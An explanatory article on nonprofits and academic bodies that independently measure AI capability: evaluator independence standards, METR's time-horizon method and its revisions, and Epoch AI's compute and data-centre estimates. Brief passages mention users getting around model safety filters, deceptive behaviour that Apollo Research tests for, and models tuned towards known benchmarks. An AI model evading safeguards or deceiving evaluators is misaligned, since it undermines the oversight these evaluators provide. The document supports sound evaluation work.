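# Nonprofits and academic consortia as independent measurers of AI capability

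## Who measures AI from outside, and what independence means

Outside measurement of AI is the testing of AI models by organisations that neither build the most capable models nor belong to a government. The companies that build those models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are called frontier labs. They test their own models and publish many of the results. A few governments, notably those of Britain and the United States, also run testing institutes. The outside measurers are a small group of nonprofits, university centres, consortia and young companies. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests models' ability to carry out long technical tasks unaided. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates trends in AI computing power, cost and capability. Much of what the public and legislators know about AI capability comes from organisations like these.

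### Benchmarks, elicitation, baselines and holdout sets

The basic instrument is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tester gives each task to the model, compares the answer with a key (or has a person or a second model grade it) and reports the share the model got right. Because the tasks stay the same, the scores of two models are roughly comparable. If a model solves 70 tasks out of 100, its score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. If the hundred tasks are a random draw from a larger pool, the model's true success rate on that pool could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. Another model that scores 74% may be no better, though comparing the two task by task would reduce the uncertainty.

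A score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort that a tester uses to draw out a model's best performance. A model may fail a task with one attempt and no tools but succeed with ten attempts and a code interpreter. Outside testers usually have less practice with a new model than its developers, so their elicitation errors tend to lower scores. A failure shows little about how the model would perform in a different set-up. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, therefore reports which tools, settings and agent scaffolds (software around a model that lets it act in a series of steps) it used.

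A model's score can be judged against a human baseline, which is the result people get on the same tasks. The comparison depends heavily on which people are chosen. A model can look superhuman beside hurried crowd workers and mediocre beside specialists who have a week and a library. Pay also affects the baseline, since a person on a small flat fee has little reason to persist with a hard problem.

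Benchmarks become less reliable over time because models learn from web text that may include the questions and answers, and because a lab can tune a model towards a well-known test without copying any of its items. Testers usually guard against this by keeping some of the problems from developers, as a holdout set. SecureBio regularly compares performance on its holdout tasks with performance on the rest. Suppose a model scores 80% on 200 shared tasks and 60% on 50 held back. The standard error of the difference is about 7.5 points, so a 20-point gap is unlikely to be luck, provided the two sets are equally hard. A 10-point gap would prove little, which is a good reason not to make the holdout set too small.

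Readers cannot check secret test questions for mistakes. And once a tester sends a question to a model on the lab's own servers, only the lab's promise or a contract keeps that question out of future training. SecureBio forbids firms to train on its tests and gives them only summary statistics, so that they cannot target particular tasks. The US standards agency NIST has tried another arrangement. According to the American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), researchers can now test models on unseen data inside a closed environment.

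### From the public model to the lab's records

How much a tester can learn depends heavily on what the lab lets the tester see. The most limited form of access is querying a model that is already on sale, which anyone can do. METR tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 this way in 2025, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists that evaluation under the label "no company involvement". Others can repeat such a test for as long as the same version stays available, but the test comes too late to affect the decision to release the model.

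An evaluator needs the lab's consent to test a model before release. SecureBio asks for a version close to the one the public will get, and also for one without safety filters or safety training. The second version matters because a model that refuses a question about viruses may still be able to answer it for a user who gets around the safeguards. The evaluator can report its results before launch, but usually nobody else can rerun the test on the version it tested.

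Outsiders need internal documents and conversations with staff to learn how much of a lab's own research AI now does, or whether staff followed their safety rules. Since September 2026, labs have begun to offer embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work within the company for weeks or months with access close to an employee's. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its report and a good deal of other unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication, and METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the missing material.

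An evaluator with deeper access thus learns more, but others can check less of its work. Such access is still rare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes stricter audits of the labs, describes current outside assessment as relying mostly on public-level access, with a few limited pilots that go further.

### Why outsiders measure when labs publish

Frontier labs publish long reports on their own models, but even with accurate numbers, a lab can flatter its product by choosing which benchmarks to report, how many attempts to allow and which rival to compare it with. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation firm Humane Intelligence, said in a keynote recorded in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Chowdhury has a professional interest in outside evaluation, but the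 labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, concedes part of the point. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) credits outside assessments with confirming safety claims, adding independence of method and supplying expertise that a company may lack.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a further reason. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read that material and report reasoned conclusions. On this account, they examine it on the public's behalf, which is useful only if they can report unfavorable findings.

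*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the design of licensed verification bodies, observes that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. Companies can keep this control even when they bring in an outside evaluator, so outside testing is not necessarily independent.

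### The kinds of outside measurer

Outside measurers differ in legal form and in where they get their money. Four kinds account for most of the well-known work.

| Kind | Example | What it measures | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor-funded nonprofit | METR | Ability to complete long tasks; risk at frontier labs | Donations, plus free model access from labs |
| University centre | Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models | Model performance; openness of companies | University money, grants and gifts |
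| Contributor or member consortium | MLCommons, maker of the AILuminate benchmark | Safety of model responses | Members, including AI companies |
| Former academic project turned company | Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences between models | Investors and sales of evaluation services |

Being a nonprofit or an academic consortium does not fully determine how independent an evaluator is. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens (the units companies use to measure and bill model use). SecureBio asks some firms to cover the cost of an assessment and takes nothing from others. It discloses which firms pay and refuses any funding that depends on the result. Both describe themselves as independent evaluators, but they have different rules about accepting money, and a consortium with labs among its members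 has different rules again.

### What independence requires

The nearest thing to a common standard is AEF-1, whose full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators which, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs. The Forum published it on 4 December 2025. Its main conditions apply to one evaluation at a time:

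- Access: the evaluator can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can examine its internal workings.
- Resources: the evaluator has enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough.
- Analytic autonomy: the evaluator decides the scope and methods, and how to present the results.
- Transparency of method: readers learn enough about the tests, the settings and the limits on access to interpret the findings.

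SecureBio, which helped to draft the standard, sends its report to the developer before publication. The developer may identify confidential business information for removal, but may not remove a result because it is unfavourable. When SecureBio redacts material, it states whether the omission affects the conclusions.

AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest have drawn the sharpest criticism. One rule bars the company whose system is being tested from exercising "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The checklist also includes a question about whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for that company or its direct competitors. Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that an evaluator could have left the company last month, or have a job offer from it, and still truthfully answer no. The standard does contain a general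 duty to disclose relevant conflicts, so an honest evaluator might report the job offer anyway. But the objection seems right on this point, because a checklist is meant to keep disclosure from depending on what each evaluator thinks is relevant.

The AI Evaluator Forum has since gone further for embedded work. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of September 2026, it demands protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that evaluators can count on even after an unflattering report. These demands concern what happens to evaluators after their work is done, which a checklist for a single evaluation can easily miss.

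*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) includes that longer view in its definition of independence. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and to communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and their institution must be able to keep assessing over time. The paper treats all three conditions as necessary because meeting one does not guarantee another. For example, a university team that is free to publish may lose its computing credits, while a well-equipped firm with years of secure funding may have a contract that restricts what it can publish.

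The definition rests on a distinction between two kinds of authority. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how, including which harms count, which tasks to include, how to score them and who writes up the findings. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test needs. An organization often has one without the other. In a joint exercise among government institutes in 2025, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore and Britain led the testing, and the published record doesn't show Kenya running the models. In the African projects that Adan and colleagues studied, design authority alone never brought more than partial independence, though they acknowledge that this follows partly from their definitions.

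The distinction is also useful for better-funded bodies. Adan and colleagues count a resource as the evaluator's own if the evaluator controls it for the funded period and the provider cannot withdraw it at will. Philanthropic grants pass that test, while free credits from a provider pass only in part. By this rule, METR's donations would count as its own, but its tokens from the labs would not fully count. The rule probably understates dependence on donors. A foundation may be unable to stop an evaluation halfway through, but it can decline to renew the grant, so a grant that ends in two years also creates dependence under the third condition, continuity. Bak-Coleman's broader complaint is that much of the money behind the Forum's members comes from people with ties to the AI industry.

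Almost no outside measurer of closed models could meet the full definition, because a lab can nearly always cut off access to its own model. Independence is better treated as a matter of degree, and as a property of a particular measurement more than of an organisation.

### Five questions for any measurement

To judge a measurement, a reader needs to know how it was made. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal based on a survey of 28 earlier works, lists six kinds of context that an evaluation report should contain: the auditor's identity, the scope, the methodology, access to resources, the integrity of the process and the mechanisms for review. Five simpler questions cover much of the same information, as well as the report's effects.

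1. Who paid? The answer has to include free credits and computing power as well as salaries, and whether any of it depended on the result.
2. Who granted access? A test of a public model needs nobody's permission. For anything deeper the lab can say no, or say yes once and not again.
3. Who could publish? This turns on who had the last word over the text, whether the lab held a redaction right, and whether the evaluator could disclose its use.
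4. Who could check the result? Another team needs the tasks, the settings and the same version of the model to repeat a test, and secrecy about any of them, even for good reasons, leaves readers relying on trust.
5. Who acted on it? Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, contains the warning that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in a lab's decisions. An evaluator can have the money, the access and the freedom to publish, and still find that the release goes ahead on the date already in the calendar.

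## METR's time horizon: measuring AI by the length of tasks it can finish

METR can make its best-known measurement, the time horizon, mostly without a lab's permission. It rates an AI model by the length of the tasks the model can finish, measured by the time a skilled person needs. If a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take people two hours, its 50% time horizon is two hours. METR published the method in March 2025, and its chart of horizons against release dates has circulated widely since. Even *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in Transformer, notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

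METR wanted a new unit because ordinary benchmarks stop being informative as models improve. A test easy enough for GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, is trivial for a model of 2025, and GPT-2 would score zero on a test hard enough for the newer model. Neither test shows how far apart the two models are, but human working time can cover the whole range. Task length is also likely to matter because, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains, AI agents often have the skill for each step but fail at stringing many steps together.

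### From human hours to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to rewrite part of a program for testing trading strategies to try to make it run 30 times faster. Software scores every task.

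METR then hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on the tasks, collecting more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, so a single slow worker counts for less than in an ordinary average. On the tasks longer than about a minute, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and METR left the failures out of the calculation. For 21 tasks, its researchers estimated the time.

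The AI models attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, with a scaffold that gave them tools. METR counted each run as a pass or a failure. For tasks with partial scores, the pass mark was a human-level score.

The last step for each model is to fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of human time:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

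Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It groups similar tasks into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

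Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of h = 2 hours and β = 0.6. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the model's chance of success is σ(0.6 × −2) = σ(−1.2), or about 23%. For an 80% chance, we need σ(x) = 0.8, which gives x = ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and two hours halved 2.31 times is about 24 minutes, which is the model's 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

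The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. That is a factor of 3,300, or nearly twelve doublings in a little over six years. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of all the horizons against release date gives a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR computes such intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and runs, and refitting each time.

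Kwa and colleagues trust the rate at which horizons grow more than the horizon of any one model. If the suite's two-hour tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the growth rate hardly changes.

### What a two-hour horizon means

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works on its own for two hours. Success rates also vary among tasks near a model's horizon, rather than all being about 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

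The choice of people timed matters even more. METR's contractors started each task unfamiliar with the project, as a new hire or freelancer would. In a small experiment on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the people who maintained that code. The AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but not the maintainers'. By that ratio, a two-hour task on METR's scale might take someone who knows the project 7 to 24 minutes. A manager who takes "two hours" to mean two hours of an experienced employee's work will therefore expect far too much of the AI.

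### The January 2026 revision

By the end of 2025 the best models were close to the limit of what the task suite could measure. In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or because a model could get credit without doing the work. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, open-source software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

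The estimates below are 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

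The estimated horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 (interval 107 to 161), although the models had not changed. METR attributes most of the shift to the new tasks and concedes that it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The long-run doubling time stayed at about 196 days, but that comparison reuses the old estimates for the earliest models.

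### Few long tasks and wide intervals

METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the new suite and estimated the other 26. This weakness became serious within weeks, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and measured its horizon at about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and does not take the 12-hour figure literally. In May, METR put a notice on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

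The choice of curve also starts to matter when a model passes nearly every task. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its fitting procedure that had made all the curves slightly too flat. A flatter curve through a strong model's successes on short tasks reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the correction lowered recent models' horizons, by up to 20%.

A fuller check by METR (2026) later that month found that better performance could lower a model's measured horizon. When the analysis altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model's occasional failures on these short tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and without them a steeper curve fitted better. Across the alternative curves METR tried, 50% horizons for recent models were up to 35% lower and 80% horizons up to twice as high.

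Human times are noisy too. METR calculates that 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. The tasks that look longest are therefore disproportionately those with overestimated times, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might cut those horizons by 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. In response to all these problems, METR argues that most reasonable alternatives give results inside the published intervals, and that the small number of tasks causes more error than any choice of curve. This is a fair defence of the intervals, but it hardly justifies quoting the chart's point estimates without them, as people often do.

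*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous outside analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons of individual models changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, whereas METR's correction for noise lowered them. An untested possibility is that METR tended to give the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short and could make the doubling time wrong.

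*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions whether equal steps on the chart are equally hard. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Fithian dropped that assumption and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Frontier models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in those years probably reflects the scale. The scale does not explain the growth since then, from one hour to twelve.

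### Whether the curve must bend

METR fits an exponential trend to its time horizons. One objection is that the data may be the start of an S-shaped curve that will level off. (This curve would plot horizons over calendar time, unlike the curve METR fits to each model's successes.) METR replies that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that the data showed no sign of growth slowing. It also thinks an S-curve can't be determined from its early part alone.

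The algebra supports METR on that last point. Let the horizon at date T be L / (1 + e^(−r(T − T₀))), where L is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and T₀ the date at which the horizon is half the ceiling. Long before T₀, this is approximately the exponential L × e^(r(T − T₀)). Doubling the ceiling and moving T₀ later by one doubling time leaves the early values almost unchanged. The data therefore cannot distinguish a ceiling of one week from a ceiling of two weeks reached a few months later.

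But if early data cannot locate a ceiling, they also cannot rule one out, and a forecast that extends the line for years depends on assumptions about what drives progress. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that the horizon would reach one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031, but warned that the trend could change.

### Software tasks and other work

Programming work is unusually easy to check automatically, which makes it convenient both for METR to score and for developers to train AI on. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works best when software can check the answers. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress on work that is harder to verify might not have sped up in the same way.

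In reply, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to other fields, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and METR now expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR acknowledged that much of the new data was less robust than the original.

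Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is decent evidence that the trend extends beyond the tidiest problems. But software scored all of these tasks, so the result is weak evidence about work that only a person can judge. When METR later had people assess agents' work as a whole, performance dropped substantially.

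The gap looks larger still inside the labs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had published on the tasks their own staff give to AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Other people had converted those horizons from a general index of AI capability, and METR had not measured them. METR's finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same tasks could also account for much of the gap, if the companies timed tasks by employees who knew the work. Even so, Naam's figures are a good reason not to read the chart as a forecast of what AI will do in an office.

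### The update of November 2026

METR's latest revision directly addresses the question of judgement. On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented new tests of public models on skills relevant to AI research and development. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The new suite includes tasks far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), relaying reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On the original seven-month trend, the horizon would have grown from o3's 110 minutes to 40 hours in late 2027, about a year later than it did. The comparison is loose because the tasks have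 changed and most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Still, the 40-hour horizon counts against any S-curve that would have levelled off at a day or two.

METR also added open-ended tasks that no program can mark. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

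These results are useful because automated AI research would depend on the skills they cover, such as deciding what is worth testing. They are weaker evidence than the time horizons, because there are only a few judgement tasks and the design scores reflect what one organisation's staff find useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that the models fell short.

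### The developer trial

METR has also measured how AI affects the speed of real work. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who brought 246 tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

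The finding is compatible with horizons that were then around an hour and doubling quickly, because a model can outperform competent people new to the code and still waste the time of experts who know it intimately. The horizon compares AI with the newcomers, while the trial compared the experts' performance with and without AI.

METR repeated the study with newer tools. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months to February, concludes that more recent models probably do speed developers up materially, but that the study's design was unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, because they expected AI to help and did not want to work without it. This left the tasks where AI helped least, which hid part of the gain. Many developers had also begun to run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on a single task no longer measured their output. METR is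 now changing the design.

METR published the slowdown result, though an organisation that warns of fast and dangerous progress might have been tempted to withhold it. It later published evidence that the result no longer held, along with reasons to distrust that follow-up. Together with the correction that lowered METR's best-known numbers, these disclosures are better evidence of independence than a statement of principles, but they show only how METR handled findings that no lab had the power to block.

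### What METR needed from the labs

METR needed very little from AI companies for most of this work. The horizons on its results page are for public models, which METR could have bought access to. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens. Free tokens help because one evaluation now takes roughly a thousand runs, some of them very long. If a lab stopped providing them, METR's costs would rise, but the lab could not easily prevent METR from measuring a model that was on sale.

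METR's policy is to publish a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. It does not promise to cover every model. The results page still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5 after its 8 May 2026 update.

METR publishes its code and raw data, so others can check its analysis, and critics have used both. They cannot rerun the whole test, because about 85% of the tasks are private. Keeping tasks private makes it less likely that a model has trained on them, a concern that arose with Opus 4.6. Its horizon dropped from 12 hours to just over 7 when METR left out the public tasks. METR suspected that the difference came from a handful of optimisation problems at which the model was unusually good. It asked Anthropic whether the model had trained on any of the public tasks, and Anthropic said no, but METR could not verify this from outside.

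The labs also decide how long an old model stays available. When METR moved to the new suite, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available. GPT-3 was already unavailable by the time of the original paper, so its point on the chart comes from a substitute that OpenAI advertised as equivalent.

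## Epoch AI's estimates from public evidence

Epoch AI does much of its measuring with even less help from the labs than METR needs. It estimates how much computation went into a model from what the developer or the press has revealed, and the size of data centres from satellite photographs. It also combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one index. Epoch doesn't need a lab's agreement for any of this, and no lab can remove a finding before publication. But the estimates are often rough, especially for models whose developers disclose little.

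### Training compute

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models trained with more of it generally perform better, and some laws set thresholds in it. Some developers publish the figure. For the others, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, describes two main methods. One starts from the hardware:

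compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice, typically 30–50% in large training runs, because they spend time waiting for data. For ImageGPT, a model from 2020 that generates images, OpenAI disclosed only that training the largest version took roughly 2,500 days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip. Epoch assumed that OpenAI used 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's peak speed is 125 trillion operations a second, and that utilisation was 30%. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the estimate is

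2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

If utilisation was really 50%, the estimate rises to 1.35 × 10²², which is not a large change by this field's standards. A wrong guess about the number format can cause a larger error. Epoch says this error could be a factor of four for MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers did not report the format.

The other method counts operations directly. In a standard language model, each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token of text. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of six per parameter per token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters once through 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch prefers this method when it has the parameter and token counts,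 because it doesn't have to guess the utilisation.

When a developer discloses too little for either calculation, Epoch can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It takes models whose compute is known, fits a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, and reads off the compute that would usually produce the model's scores. This assumes that the developer was about as efficient as its rivals, so a lab with a better training method would appear to have used more compute than it did. Epoch warns against using these figures to study how compute affects benchmark scores, since the argument would be circular.

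Epoch AI grades its estimates by their margin of error at 90% confidence. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is speculative because it rests on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. For a speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP, the true value could be anywhere from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a nearly thousandfold range.

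Trends across many models are more reliable than estimates for individual models, provided the errors are not all in the same direction. When Epoch AI estimated growth in compute from the separate trends in compute's main components, the result did not differ significantly from the growth it had recorded directly. However, this only tests whether one set of records is consistent, and only 22 models had any estimate of utilisation. If leading developers keep disclosing less, the data will be weakest for the newest and largest models, which matter most to a forecast.

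### Data centres from permits and satellite images

AI data centres are hard to hide, even though the training runs inside them can be kept secret. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI announced an open database of the largest sites. The database's *Methodology* says staff find these sites mostly through news, company announcements and social media. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse.

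Epoch uses air-quality permits to help estimate a site's peak power. US operators normally need these permits because diesel generators pollute the air, and the permits give the number of generators and their capacity. That capacity often matches the site's peak power, but the largest AI sites increasingly install less backup, so Epoch looks for other evidence as well.

Cooling equipment is often the most useful evidence. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling system indicates how much power the computers can draw. Epoch used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to relate capacity to visible features such as the number and diameter of the fans. It multiplies the capacity of one unit by the number of units, then allows for heat from lights and power supplies.

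In the last step, Epoch converts power into a number of chips. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Epoch adds 14% for other computing equipment, for a total of about 1,450 watts per chip. A site with 100 megawatts for computing could therefore hold about 69,000 H100s. Epoch often has to infer which chips a site contains from estimates of what the company had recently bought.

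Epoch has been able to check some of its estimates against later evidence. On a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, its staff counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Epoch has found true cooling capacities in only two cases, and both estimates were almost exact. Against less direct references, such as power calculated from a known number of chips, its estimates ranged from 77% to 118% of the reference value. These results slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because Epoch had tuned it on the same reference data. Further analysis by Epoch suggests that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which is still far more accurate than a speculative estimate of training compute.

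Epoch first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin because staff had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They noticed the mistake because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might have missed a similar mistake that gave a believable figure. Using several sources for one site reduces this risk. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had figures from six sources, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

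As of 3 December 2026, the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. These rates imply that computing per watt at the record sites grows by about 40% a year. In the same research, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

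Amazon's standard buildings are hard to assess because they have no obvious fans outside, and many sites below 100 megawatts escape notice. Epoch often cannot tell which AI company is renting a building, or how much of it. Outsiders would also struggle to repeat the whole procedure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its methodology but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. Epoch's model is still much easier to question than the comparable one that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells privately.

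### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Data centres show how much computing companies can do, and a separate index tracks what their models can do with it. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) explains that it combines scores from 41 benchmarks, so that models released years apart can share a scale even if no single test suits both. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. For each model and benchmark, the expected score is

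score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability increases. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the index lists two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08. A model with a capability of 150 should score σ(0.21 × 4.6), or 72%, on ARC-AGI but only σ(0.08 × 4.6), or 59%, on WeirdML. Rearranging the formula gives C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α for a score s. A score of 72% corresponds to a capability of about 150 on ARC-AGI and about 157 on WeirdML.

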